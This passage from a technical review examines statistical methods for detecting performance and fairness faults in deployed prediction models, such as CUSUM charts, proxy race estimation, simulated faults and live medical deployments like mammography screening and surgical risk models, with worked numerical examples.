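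| Method | Result in the simulations |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected PPV and NPV | Fastest when the whole population changed, among the slowest in some other settings |
| Overall PPV and NPV, corrected | Sometimes faster and sometimes slower than the subgroup version |
| Subgroup PPV and NPV, corrected | Order depended on how widespread the fault was and whether it fell within a known subgroup |
| Overconfident risks by subgroup | Consistently the most powerful of the corrected methods, especially for smaller faults |

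The uncorrected chart was fast partly for the wrong reason, since PPV had already dropped when the model went live. Randomisation sped up detection when the fault affected patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the fault affected patients without follow-up, who were more common in the observational data. It made little difference to the third criterion.

The study plots the share of runs with an alarm over time but doesn't report average delays, so a hospital can't use it to set an alarm limit. The ranking is still fairly convincing for this setting because the simulation's simplifications favoured the losing methods. It gave them more lenient limits than usual and ignored errors in the estimated treatment probabilities. Feng and colleagues conclude that using the third criterion with ordinary observational data is reasonable. A hospital whose model gives only one risk per patient would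 first have to extend it to predict risk under each treatment.

### Correcting predicted outcomes with a few true ones

When finding out an outcome takes a biopsy or a review of the notes, the hospital may have true outcomes, or labels, for only a few patients. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine these with labels that a second model generates for everyone else. In its simplest form, the estimate is

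error rate by generated labels, among unreviewed patients + (true error rate − error rate by generated labels, among reviewed patients)

Suppose reviewers check 30 of group B's 300 patients. The hospital's model is wrong for 9% of the other 270, judged by the generated labels. Among the 30 reviewed patients, it is wrong for 4 by the true labels and 3 by the generated ones. The correction is therefore 1/30, or 3.3 percentage points, which is added to the 9% to give an estimated error rate of 12.3%. The method can also give the generated labels less weight when they have been less useful in the past.

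The monitor uses Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule for a tolerated decline and calculates the bounds from the corrected estimates. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level, however inaccurate the second model is. However, the monitor needs at least one true label at every step, and the labelled patients must be drawn from the same population as the unlabelled ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested it with one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per step, and an overall false alarm allowance of 25%.

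| Task | Error rate passes the tolerance | Alarm with both kinds of label | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | step 600 | about 760 | about 800 |
| A language model answering questions | step 280 | about 500 | about 530 |

The generated labels shortened the delay by about 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. An alternative that used no true labels never raised an alarm in the first task. On the question-answering task, the alarm came at step 450 with the strongest second model and at step 509 with the weakest.

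Generated labels can also delay the alarm. The corrected estimate can take a wider range of values than a simple error rate, so its bound starts out wider, and the alarm comes later unless the generated labels reduce the variance enough to make up for the difference. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, found a similar limit for estimating an average. With n true labels and normally distributed data, a related method beats using the true labels alone only if the correlation between true and generated labels is at least 1/√(n − 2). This minimum is 0.19 for 30 labels and 0.5 for six. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) proposes a different method for medical audits where only a tiny share of the data is labeled. The method uses other patient information to recalibrate the predicted outcomes.

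For a subgroup with very few labels, the false alarm guarantee holds only if the hospital monitors that subgroup separately and reviews a random sample of its patients. For example, if using the second model understates error by 5 points in group B and not at all in group A, a correction estimated from both groups together adds back only 0.65 points, because group B is 13% of patients. The guarantee also fails if the hospital reviews only patients whom doctors chose to test. Even when it holds, it doesn't cover detection, which generated labels improve least where true labels are scarcest.

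### Monitoring without any outcomes

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) monitor a deployed model without new outcomes. They train a second model on old records to predict how large the first model's error will be for each person. The second model must usually rank large errors above small ones, but its predictions can otherwise be inaccurate. They then choose a cutoff on its predictions so that at most 20% of the old cases above it had small errors. After launch, the monitor tracks the share of new cases above the cutoff and raises an alarm when that share rises too far.

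Its false alarm guarantee depends on the assumption that cases the second model wrongly marks as large errors do not become more common after launch. In the experiments, this assumption held only about half the time, though the excess was often below one percentage point.

Across thousands of artificial changes to four datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. In a more realistic experiment, models trained on one US state's census data from 2014 predicted incomes in other states and years. The method detected 48% of harmful changes with 2% false alarms, while averaging detected 1%. These figures are for a more sensitive version of the method, which compares only the large errors that the second model identifies. The version that guards against a rise in all large errors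 missed every change in one of the four datasets.

The guarantee is weak within a small subgroup. A one-point excess of wrongly marked cases among all patients would be an excess of nearly 8 points in group B if all the extra cases were in that group. More importantly, the monitor uses only patients' characteristics. If group B's miss rate doubles because the same symptoms now mean something different, the share above the cutoff stays the same and the alarm never fires. The method is better suited to deciding when to review more records than to ruling out a problem with the model.

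### Estimated group membership

A hospital may not know which patients are in group B, because health records often lack reliable data on race and ethnicity (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, *De-Biasing the Bias*, 2024). US lenders may not collect these data for non-mortgage loans (*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, 2019). Organisations therefore often estimate race from surname and address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Meta has also used BISG for advertising (*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

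BISG takes the share of people with the person's surname who belong to each group and multiplies it by the share of that group's population who live in the person's area. Suppose 30% of people with the surname are Black and 70% are white, and a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in the area. The weights are 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 and 0.70 × 1 = 0.7, so the probability that the person is Black is 1.2/1.9, or 63%. The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group, an assumption that fails when relatives live near each other.

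Accuracy is lowest for some of the smallest groups. Wastvedt and colleagues cite AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest US groups, but 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives.

Errors in group membership can shrink the measured gap between groups by mixing them. If true sensitivity is 0.80 in group A and 0.60 in group B, but only 74% of the positives assigned to group B belong there and the rest come from group A, then group B's measured sensitivity is 0.65. The measured gap is 15 points instead of 20, and an alarm needs almost twice as much data to detect it.

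Errors can also enlarge a gap. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters with self-reported race to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and gender. They also estimated each voter's race from first name, surname and address. Of the voters assigned to the Black group, 74% had reported being Black.

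| How they measured the Black–white gap | Monthly premium gap |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | $2.66 |
| Estimated race, with only the mixing of groups | $1.71 |
| Estimated race, with actual premiums | $3.42 |

For the middle row, they replaced each premium with the average for the voter's self-reported race, which left mixing as the only source of error. With actual premiums, a second effect more than cancelled the error from mixing. The method is more likely to count white people in mostly Black areas as Black, and Black people in mostly white areas as white, so differences between the estimated groups partly reflect differences between neighbourhoods. Premiums in this dataset vary only with ZIP code, age and gender, which makes the effect of location unusually strong. But a hospital could see the same pattern if its model works worse for patients from poorer areas.

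An organisation can use the probabilities as weights instead of assigning each person to one group. The live system in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) does this. Group B's miss rate is then the sum of the group B probabilities for missed positives, divided by the same sum for all positives. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that weighting often understates a gap, but is unbiased in large samples if race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname, address and other recorded characteristics.

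Wastvedt and colleagues derived the bias of weighted performance measures. For the miss rate, it depends on the average error in the probabilities among missed positives (e) and among caught positives (e′):

bias = [(1 − m) × M × e − m × (1 − M) × e′] / q

Here m is the group's measured miss rate, M is the overall miss rate and q is the group's share of positives. Group B has 7% of the positives. If both miss rates are 0.20 and the probabilities are one point too high for missed positives and one point too low for caught ones, group B's miss rate looks nearly 5 points too high.

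In their simulations, sampling error was usually larger than this bias, and they expect the same in small groups. The bias is less of a concern for a single audit than for a monitor that runs for years, because sampling error shrinks as data accumulate and the bias does not. The monitor could eventually show strong evidence of a gap that doesn't exist. Comparing group B with its own past removes much of a constant bias, but not a bias that changes as people move or the patient mix shifts.

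*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) likewise concludes that bias is probably the main error in BISG, so an ordinary confidence interval won't reveal it. Wastvedt and colleagues suggest recalculating the result over a plausible range of e and e′. A hospital could choose that range by asking a sample of patients for their race. With errors of up to one point in either direction, a measured gap of 12 points in group B could be between about 6 and 18 points before allowing for chance, so a monitor with a 10-point margin should report "cannot tell".

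## Simulations with a known fault

When an alarm fires on live data, a hospital often can't tell whether the alarm was correct, and it may never learn about faults that caused no alarm. In a simulation, researchers decide when a fault starts and whom it affects, so they can count missed faults and false alarms and measure the delay before each detection. They can also include complications that the formulas for group B left out, such as a baseline estimated from a short period.

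### One monitor, 48 runs

*KAISEN* tested its monitor on 16 synthetic disease tasks, including diabetes, sepsis and stroke. For each task it generated three patient cohorts, each from a different random seed, for a total of 48 runs. A seed is the starting number for a random number generator, so changing it produces different patients under the same rules.

Each run has 40 windows of 1,200 patients. The monitor compares uninsured or Medicaid patients (the disadvantaged group) with commercially insured ones, and tracks the gap in sensitivity or the gap in false positive rate, whichever is larger. The first eight windows set the baseline mean and standard deviation, and the next twelve contain no fault. From window 20, the simulation lowers the scores of positives in the disadvantaged group, so the model misses more of them. A CUSUM adds up the amount by which each window's gap exceeds the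 baseline mean plus an allowance of 0.005. It fires when the total reaches a chosen multiple of the baseline standard deviation or 0.15, whichever is higher.

Feng and colleagues fixed the false alarm rate before comparing methods in their simulations, while *KAISEN* varied the alarm limit and counted what happened.

| Alarm limit (standard deviations) | Faults found, of 48 | Average delay when found | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm | Average run length |
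|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 11 | 10 windows |
| 6 | 40 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 5 | 21 windows |
| 8 | 38 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 3 | 52 windows |

The average run length is the number of fault-free windows, 48 × 12 = 576, divided by the number of false alarms. The hospital in the running example would fill a window of 1,200 patients in about 16 days, so these limits would give a false alarm every 5, 11 or 27 months. The hospital's chart would be noisier, because group B makes up 13% of its patients, compared with about 30% for the disadvantaged group in *KAISEN*.

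In the table's totals, the strictest limit removes four-fifths of the false alarms and misses only three more faults than the most lenient limit. These totals may be misleading because they combine three cohorts that behaved very differently.

### Why the errors followed the seed

At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from five of the 16 runs with one seed. Seven of the eight missed faults came from another seed. With the remaining seed, the monitor found 15 of 16 faults and raised no false alarms. The results differed little between diseases.

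The false alarms probably arose because the monitor had set the baseline too low in some runs, which made the chart count ordinary gaps as excess. For the seed that produced them, the baseline gap averaged 0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between runs. *KAISEN* contrasts this with a baseline of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Eight windows are too few to prevent such errors in the baseline. With a standard deviation of about 0.05 per window, the baseline mean has a standard error of 0.05/√8 = 0.018, more than three times the allowance. If the estimate is two standard errors too low, the total rises by about 0.03 per window and reaches the average limit of 0.31 in ten windows, even without a fault.

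The average run length in the table is probably too short, because several of the 27 false alarms are probably one long excursion counted again in each window. The five runs with false alarms had 60 fault-free windows in total, so an alarm fired about every two windows. A chart that restarted from zero after each alarm could hardly climb back above its limit that fast. If each of the five runs really had one false alarm, the average run length would be 115 windows instead of 21. A chart that was already above its limit when the fault began may also have been counted as an immediate detection.

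The missed faults have a different explanation, involving how the monitor sets its limit. Noisier streams stray further from their mean by chance, so *KAISEN* gives them a higher limit to prevent false alarms. But faults are also harder to detect in noisy streams, and the higher limit makes them harder still. The seed with most of the misses had a baseline standard deviation of 0.054 and an average limit of 0.33, compared with 0.048 and 0.29 for the seed with neither problem.

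That difference is too small to account for all the misses. Seven runs with the noisy seed went undetected even at the most lenient setting, where their limit would average about 0.22, well below the 0.29 at which the monitor found 15 of 16 faults in the quieter cohort. With a limit of 0.22, a lasting increase of only 0.02 in the gap would set off the alarm after about 15 windows on average, and the runs continued for 20 windows after the fault began. In those seven runs, the fault must have barely widened the measured gap, or the baseline must have been too high.

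*KAISEN* concludes that a limit tuned on one cohort does not transfer to another, and recommends no default. It advises choosing an average run length in advance and calibrating the limit on fault-free data from the population where the model will run. A longer baseline period would also help, since using 32 windows instead of eight would reduce the standard error of the mean to 0.009.

Another option is the calibration CUSUM from the section on control charts, which needs no estimated baseline. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) describes a version that sets its limits from a chosen false alarm rate. In simulations with well-calibrated predictions, the run lengths closely matched the design. This depends on the predictions being well calibrated at release. If the model slightly understates group B's risk at that point, the chart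 will raise false alarms more often than planned.

### Gaps smaller than the data can detect

*KAISEN* also tested for gaps at a single point in time, using 15 attributes in each disease task. For each attribute, it compared the largest gap between groups with the minimum detectable gap, calculated from the number of positives in the smallest group. In 12 of the 15, the observed gap was smaller than the minimum detectable gap, so the audit was underpowered to detect a gap of that size.

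| Attribute | Average gap | Positives in the smallest group | Minimum detectable gap | Tasks with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0.51 | 39 | 0.29 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 0.27 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.19 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.11 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.03 | 149 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

The gap between age groups was 0.11, but the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 0.33 or more, so the right status for age is "cannot tell". The smallest age group had about 30 positives, as many as group B has in a month.

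Dividing each gap by its minimum detectable gap better predicted which attributes would reach significance, raising the rank correlation with the number of significant tasks from 0.56 to 0.78. The largest gap, 0.70, was for combinations of race and insurance. The smallest such combination had about three positives, giving a minimum detectable gap of 1.02, which is larger than any gap can be. *KAISEN* reported these combinations without testing them.

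The "underpowered" label is only a rough warning, however. Seven of the 12 attributes with this label still had significant gaps in all 16 tasks, partly because *KAISEN*'s formula assumes that the comparison group is as small as the smallest group, and partly because the significance tests pooled patients from all three cohorts. If the comparison group is much larger, the formula overstates the minimum detectable gap by up to 41%. A hospital should therefore still run the test when the ratio is below 1.

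### A fixed limit of 0.1 in eight domains

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) used the same limit everywhere instead of adapting it to noise. The study tested 21 models in eight evaluations, with two or three models in each, in fields including criminal justice, healthcare and farm lending. Narla first adjusted every model with a tool that gives each group its own cutoff, so that the share of people flagged would differ less between groups. The monitor then tracked the gap in that share between the most-flagged and least-flagged groups.

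A gap below 0.1 counted as acceptable, following a convention among researchers. To allow a little slack, the CUSUM added up only the excess over 0.11, and it raised an alert when the total passed 0.1. To simulate a fault, Narla moved the gap linearly from its adjusted value 60% of the way back to its value before the adjustment.

| Result | Models | What happened to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm within two steps of deployment | 9 | It was already between 0.19 and 0.71 |
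| Alarm seven or eight steps into the fault | 5 | It rose from 0.01–0.03 to about 0.2 |
| No alarm | 7 | In six models it never reached 0.1; in one it peaked near 0.13 |

The nine early alarms went off because the adjustment had failed to bring those models' gaps below 0.1, not because of any change. Comparing each gap with the limit on the first day would have shown this. That check is still useful, because an audit could record a model as improved when its gap has fallen only from 0.29 to 0.19.

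Four of the nine also depended on how Narla measured the gap or set the cutoffs. Narla compared the most-flagged and least-flagged groups regardless of size, and one group in the census data had only five people in the test set. Without groups of fewer than 30 people, the gaps for two census models fell from 0.35 and 0.37 to 0.11 and 0.08, too low for an early alarm, so those alarms came from a handful of people. Narla had fitted the cutoffs for two other models to the models' own training records, a mistake that an organisation could fix by choosing cutoffs on separate records. Doing so reduced their gaps from 0.36 to 0.01 and from 0.25 to 0.04.

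A limit of 0.1 can trigger an alert by chance when there is little data, as the 10-point rule can for group B. One evaluation used data on 395 school pupils. Holding back a fifth of them for testing, as Narla did with the larger datasets, would leave a test set of 79. If the model flags about half of the pupils, the gap between two groups of 40 has a standard error of about 0.11.

In the running example, the same limit would be too lenient. The model flags 24% of patients in group A and 17% in group B. If group B's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the model flags 15% of group B. The gap grows from 7 points to 9, which is still within the limit, so the alarm would not fire even though the model misses twice as many positives in group B.

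The size of the simulated fault largely determined the other results. Each fault was a share of the model's earlier correction, so the most successfully corrected models got the largest faults. Seven models triggered no alarm. Six of them had faults that could not take them past the limit. For the two farm-lending models, the adjustment had widened the gap, so the simulated fault narrowed it. The seventh model would have triggered an alarm within about five more steps if the gap had stayed at its peak. All five models that triggered an alarm during the fault used the same law-school data, which the study included twice.

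Narla therefore uses the three groups to describe how the monitor behaves, not to show which fields are most fragile. The results also can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate, because the simulated fault follows a fixed line with no random variation.

### Detectors that don't know where to look

*KAISEN* and Narla chose the groups to monitor in advance. Giobergia and de Alfaro (2024), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, compared detectors on faults they introduced in randomly chosen subgroups by reversing recorded outcomes in census data and blurring photographs of faces. Seven standard detectors tracked overall performance. Their own method, DriftInspector, compared recent accuracy with accuracy in an earlier window for every subgroup that made up at least 1% of the training data.

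| Detector | Missed faults, census | False alarms, census | Missed faults, photographs | False alarms, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriftInspector | 15% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Page-Hinkley (a relative of the CUSUM) | 26% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 57% |
| ADWIN (compares older and newer data) | 45% | 0% | 24% | 0% |

The false alarm figures are the share of fault-free runs with at least one alarm. DriftInspector's low figure for the census data is notable because it monitored 192,099 overlapping subgroups. At the usual limit of 1.96 standard errors, about 9,600 of them would cross the limit by chance in a single comparison. DriftInspector used a limit of 5 standard errors, which about 0.1 would cross by chance under the normal approximation. Giobergia and de Alfaro found that 5 was close to the best limit for small subgroups in these same census experiments, so the results may somewhat overstate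 how well the method works. The method also requires known outcomes.

A companion study, *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024), varied the size of the faulty subgroup in artificial loan data. Four detectors that monitored overall performance were nearly perfect when the subgroup made up about 10% of the data or more, but missed many faults below that size. Their false alarm rates hardly changed with subgroup size.

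An overall chart may not be enough for the hospital, even though group B is above that 10%, because the simulated faults were severe. In one illustration, accuracy fell to zero in a subgroup that made up 2% of the data. If group B's miss rate doubles, the model makes only six more errors a month among 2,300 patients, which raises the overall error rate by 0.26 percentage points, less than half of its monthly standard error.

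*FMMO* (2026) also found that altering the age and race data barely changed overall accuracy but raised false positive rates by 33% for the protected group and 26% for the privileged group. Age was not among the five most influential features in the model's explanations before or after the change, so a monitor based on those explanations would have missed the problem.

A chart of overall performance can detect an influx of patients from a subgroup on which the model performs poorly. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* simulated this with batches of 1,000 mammograms. It tracked overall sensitivity with a CUSUM chart and raised one subgroup's share by 30 percentage points after 100 batches.

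| Subgroup added | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women | 1 | 1 batch |
| Women aged 80 or older | 4 | 2 batches |

The delays are short, but the researchers tuned the chart's allowance against a known fault, and a hospital couldn't tune it against a fault that hasn't happened yet. The added patients belong to a group that the model already served badly, so the alarm doesn't mean that the model has become worse for anyone.

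Charts of the model's inputs have similar problems with small samples. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* simulated 30 days without change and checked them with the population stability index, which measures how far the distribution of a variable has moved. With the usual limit of 0.2, the index raised alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 people, on about 12 days with batches of 150, and on fewer than two days with batches of 200. Group B has about 70 patients a week, so a weekly check at this limit would raise an alarm almost every week, while a monthly check of 300 patients would rarely raise one by chance.

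### Faults that the researchers chose

A detection rate from a simulation applies only to faults like the simulated ones. Reversed outcomes and blurred photographs are much more abrupt than the changes in the veterans' surgical models, where the accuracy gap between women and men widened over ten years. Researchers can simulate slow faults, but only records of real models can show how large and sudden faults usually are.

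Simulations also can't show how common faults are, because the researchers decide how many runs have one. Giobergia and de Alfaro used equal numbers of runs with and without a fault. At DriftInspector's error rates on the census data, 98% of the runs with an alarm would then contain a real fault. With the same detector and alarm limit, that figure would be about 52% if only one run in 50 had a fault.

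How often faults occur also affects the choice between *KAISEN*'s limits. Lowering the limit from 8 to 4 standard deviations finds three more faults in 48 and adds about 0.08 false alarms per window. The hospital would get about ten extra false alarms per fault if it had a fault every five years, and about two if it had one every year. The lower limit may be worth using if faults are yearly, but not if they are five years apart.

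Most of these studies also assume that outcomes arrive immediately. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a one-month delay in outcomes prevented an alarm on falling PPV from firing within the simulated period.

The response to an alarm is easiest to simulate when it is automatic. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) studied models that keep learning from new data and adapt when a detector fires. Frequent false alarms made the models less accurate in nearly all cases. Alarm fatigue and unclear authority among hospital staff are harder to simulate. These simulations measure delay only until the alarm fires, but patients remain at risk until somebody fixes the problem.

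## Historical records and live deployments

Real records show how fast models change in practice, how much data each subgroup supplies, and what people do when a chart crosses its limit. Unlike simulations, they can't give exact counts of false alarms and missed faults.

### Ten years of surgical predictions

Davis and colleagues analysed 1,739,666 operations on US veterans between 2013 and 2023. They trained three models on the 2013 operations to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then measured each model's performance every quarter by sex and by race. They tracked the gaps between groups over time and tested how updating a model for everyone at once affects subgroups.

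The updating procedure monitored only the population as a whole, as is usual. A drift detector raised an alarm when predicted and observed risks moved further apart. A second test then picked the mildest correction that was good enough, with options ranging from leaving the model alone to reshaping its predicted risks. This led to 12 updates in ten years: two for the mortality model, four for pneumonia and six for readmission. Four came in 2020, when the pandemic began, and four in 2014, the first year of monitoring. Some of the early updates probably corrected errors present from the start, since the pneumonia model already predicted about 8% more cases than occurred in the 2013 test data.

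The updates had no consistent effect on the gaps between groups.

| Gap | Without updates | With updates for the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, women and men, readmission | widened | returned to near its starting size |
| Accuracy, women and men, mortality | widened | widened less |
| Accuracy, women and men, pneumonia | widened | no detectable effect |
| Accuracy, Black and White patients, pneumonia | widened | accuracy improved for both, but the gap remained |
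| Accuracy, Black and White patients, readmission | stable | no effect |
| Calibration, women and men, pneumonia | narrowed | stable, and wider than without updates in later years |

In the last row, the gap narrowed because calibration got worse for men while holding steady for women. An alarm based only on the gap would not have gone off, even though the model had deteriorated for over 90% of the patients. The updates then helped men more than women, which kept the gap open, so the model without updates would have looked better on the gap alone.

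The race gap for pneumonia has a similar complication, because accuracy started 1.3 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients and then fell faster for Black patients. The gap must have closed before it opened in the other direction, so an alarm based on its size would have missed the first part of the decline. Charting each group's accuracy against its own past would have avoided both problems.

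Davis and colleagues think the updates favoured men because the data contained ten times as many operations on men. Suppose, for example, that a model starts to overstate men's risk by 2 points but is still right for women, who make up 9% of patients. An update that subtracts the average error lowers everyone's predicted risk by 1.8 points. Men's predictions are then only 0.2 points too high, but women's are 1.8 points too low. An organisation should therefore repeat the subgroup checks after every update, even if overall performance has improved.

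Updates can also set off an alarm by changing how many people the model flags. The readmission model's sensitivity rose over the years without updates but fell below its starting level of 0.69 with them, even though accuracy and calibration recovered. Readmissions had fallen from 9.3% of operations to 7.3%, so the original model probably came to overstate risk and put more patients above the fixed cutoff of 8.8%. Recalibration lowered the scores again, and fewer patients crossed the cutoff. A hospital that recalibrates a model should reconsider its cutoff at the same time, because recalibration alone may trigger an alarm on sensitivity.

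Even a national health system has little data on some subgroups. Women had about 9% of the operations, and only about 36 women in the 2013 test data developed pneumonia, judging by the width of the confidence interval for the sex gap in sensitivity. A typical later quarter would have had about 50. With 50 positives, the smallest detectable gap in sensitivity is about 20 percentage points. This probably explains why the clear trends were in accuracy, specificity (the share of people without the outcome whom the model doesn't flag) and calibration, which are calculated from all or nearly all of the operations.

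The race analyses covered only Black and White patients, because the other groups were too small to follow by quarter. Native American and Alaska Native patients had about 290 operations a quarter. At the overall pneumonia rate, that means about seven positives.

The study is good evidence that gaps change after release and that whole-population updates don't reliably control them. It is weaker evidence on any single trend, because Davis and colleagues tested many measures without correcting for multiple comparisons, though they used a stricter significance level of 1%. They also didn't run an alarm on the gaps, so their results don't show how often one would have fired.

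### Reusing a few women's mammograms

*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, described in the last section, simulated an influx of badly served patients using real images from a collection of 217,672 mammograms at Emory University. The researchers drew each batch at random from this collection and set the alarm limit at four standard deviations of the measure they were charting.

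The collection has only 67 positive mammograms from Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women. Raising this group's share by 30 points adds 300 of its mammograms to every batch of 1,000, and about 12 of those 300 are positive. In 100 batches, each of the 67 would appear about 18 times. Each examination has nearly four images on average, so the 67 may come from as few as 17 examinations. The alarm after one batch therefore depends on the model's output for a few women's images, and images from other women in the group could have given a different delay.

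The outcome was also a proxy, because a mammogram counted as positive if a radiologist had rated it suspicious or worse, whether or not a biopsy later found cancer. If radiologists misjudge images from some group, a chart based on their ratings can't reveal the error.

### A change of machine in breast screening

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography model on old records and then in live use. In the UK, two specialists normally read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. The researchers ran the model on 115,973 past screens from five services and compared it with the first reader. They counted every cancer found within 39 months, including those that both readers had missed. The model caught 54% of them and the first reader 44%.

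The study found no systematic differences between demographic subgroups, but two groups failed a test requiring the model's sensitivity to be no more than 5 percentage points below the first reader's. Among women from the most deprived areas, the model's sensitivity was 7 points higher than the reader's, and the group failed only because the confidence interval ran from 10 points worse to 24 points better. Among women of mixed ethnicity, there were 21 cancers, and the model caught one fewer than the reader. The right status for both groups is "cannot tell", and Kelly and colleagues make the same point about the small numbers.

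They estimate that each subgroup needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers for an interval of plus or minus 5 points around its sensitivity. This is about right for a sensitivity near 0.90, which the model reached when only screen-detected cancers were counted. Its sensitivity for all cancers was 0.54, and the same precision at that level requires about 380 cancers. They also equate 150 to 200 cancers with 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at the study's rate of about eight screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, it would take 19,000 to 25,000.

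The largest subgroup difference was between two types of imaging machine from the same manufacturer. The model recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the newer type and 6.3% of those imaged on the older one. This is an increase of about 73%, though Kelly and colleagues later describe it as a doubling. The two groups of women may also have differed in other ways. Only 4% of the screens came from the newer type, so the difference raised the overall recall rate by just 0.2 points, which was probably too little to notice on a chart of the overall rate.

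A chart for each machine could have caught the change quickly, because the recall rate is known as soon as the model has read the images. Detecting a rise from 6.3% to 10.9% with 80% power takes about 360 mammograms. Equipment, site and laboratory method are worth adding as subgroups, although they are not patient traits, because they provide early warnings with little effort and a fault in one machine can mostly affect the people who live near it.

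#### The live trial

From November 2023 the model ran at 12 London sites belonging to two of the screening services. It read 9,266 women's mammograms but did not influence anyone's care. The team had set the cutoffs on images from around 2016. Full outcomes were more than three years away, so they monitored the recall rate instead and aimed to keep the model's rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. They also aimed to keep the predicted number of cases sent to a panel for a final decision below 2.5 times the usual level.

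After about two weeks they looked at the figures, found both services far above the first limit, and changed the cutoffs.

| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's recall rate at first | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader's recall rate | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Difference | 7.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Model's recall rate after the change | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader's recall rate | 4.7% | 4.7% |
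| Difference | 2.0 points | 5.3 points |

The initial alarm was clearly right, since the first period at Service 1 covered 1,358 women, enough to put the standard error of the model's recall rate under 1 point. Changing the cutoff worked there but left Service 2 at more than twice the limit, and the published results show no second change. A team that corrects a model should keep the chart running to see whether the correction was enough.

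The comparison also depends on who comes for screening. In the past records, the model recalled fewer first-time attenders than the human reader did (7.1% against 11.8%), but more women overall (6.5% against 5.5%). Among returning women, its recall rate was therefore about 2 points higher than the reader's. If a service began to screen a larger share of returning women, the overall gap could approach the 2-point limit without any change in the model.

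The trial found 73 cancers in total, too few to show whether the new cutoffs treated subgroups equally. At that rate, reaching 150 in a subgroup with a tenth of the women would take nearly three and a half years. Kelly and colleagues suggest using rolling windows of several lengths and more than one fairness measure, which would help organise the data but would not shorten the time needed to observe enough cancers.

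The historical part is also incomplete, because the researchers left out women without a later negative screen to be sure which women were healthy. They acknowledge that this may have removed women who struggle to attend regularly. Those women may be the ones a subgroup monitor most needs to cover.

### Charting a model's output in radiology

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that needs no outcome data. FAMOS runs inside each hospital and shares only summary figures with a central dashboard. The team simulated live use by having two commercial models read 898 old chest X-rays from one group of British hospitals and 564 from another.

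For each abnormality a model could report, the researchers first estimated how often it should appear given the patient's age and sex. They then used a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart to test for a doubling or halving of the odds. They set the alarm limits by simulating 5,000 runs without a change, so that each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm. Four charts raised alarms. One model reported one finding more often than expected and two others less often, and the second model reported more suspected masses in the middle of the chest than expected.

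These four alarms may all be false. Every finding had two charts, one for each direction, and nobody corrected for the number of charts. If each model reported 20 findings, there would be 80 charts, and chance alone would produce 80 × 0.05 = 4 false alarms on average. Luis and colleagues accept that some signals may be due to chance. They did not study any corrective action.

The charts that raised no alarm are also hard to interpret. For a finding that appears in 1% of X-rays, a doubling of the odds provides about 0.004 units of evidence per image, or 3.4 units over all 898. A test by betting with a 5% limit requires 3.0 units, so such a chart could easily miss a doubling that lasted throughout the study. Splitting the images by sex or race would leave each chart with even less evidence. FAMOS adjusts for age and sex but has no separate charts for women, men or age groups, so a change in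 one group would be diluted among the rest.

A rise in positive readings also has several possible causes. The model's behaviour might have changed, the scanner might be producing different images, or more patients might have the disease. Without outcome data, staff have to look at the X-rays to work out the cause.

A separate check for unusual images flagged 78 of the 898, or 9%. But the procedure set its limit near the level that a tenth of the images would exceed, so it would have flagged roughly that share of any collection, whatever its quality. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the flagged images had real quality problems, such as bad positioning. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many of the other 820 had problems too. Reviewing a random 100 of them would have given an estimate. If ten of those were poor, the estimate would be about 82 missed images.

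The third part of FAMOS tracked whether human readers agreed with the model. Four readers at each site judged 18 cases in each of ten sessions. Agreement stayed at about 72% at one site. At the other, the study's fitted trend rose from about 70% to 83%, a statistically significant increase. This trend appeared only when the researchers combined the four readers' data, so no single reader's chart crossed its limit.

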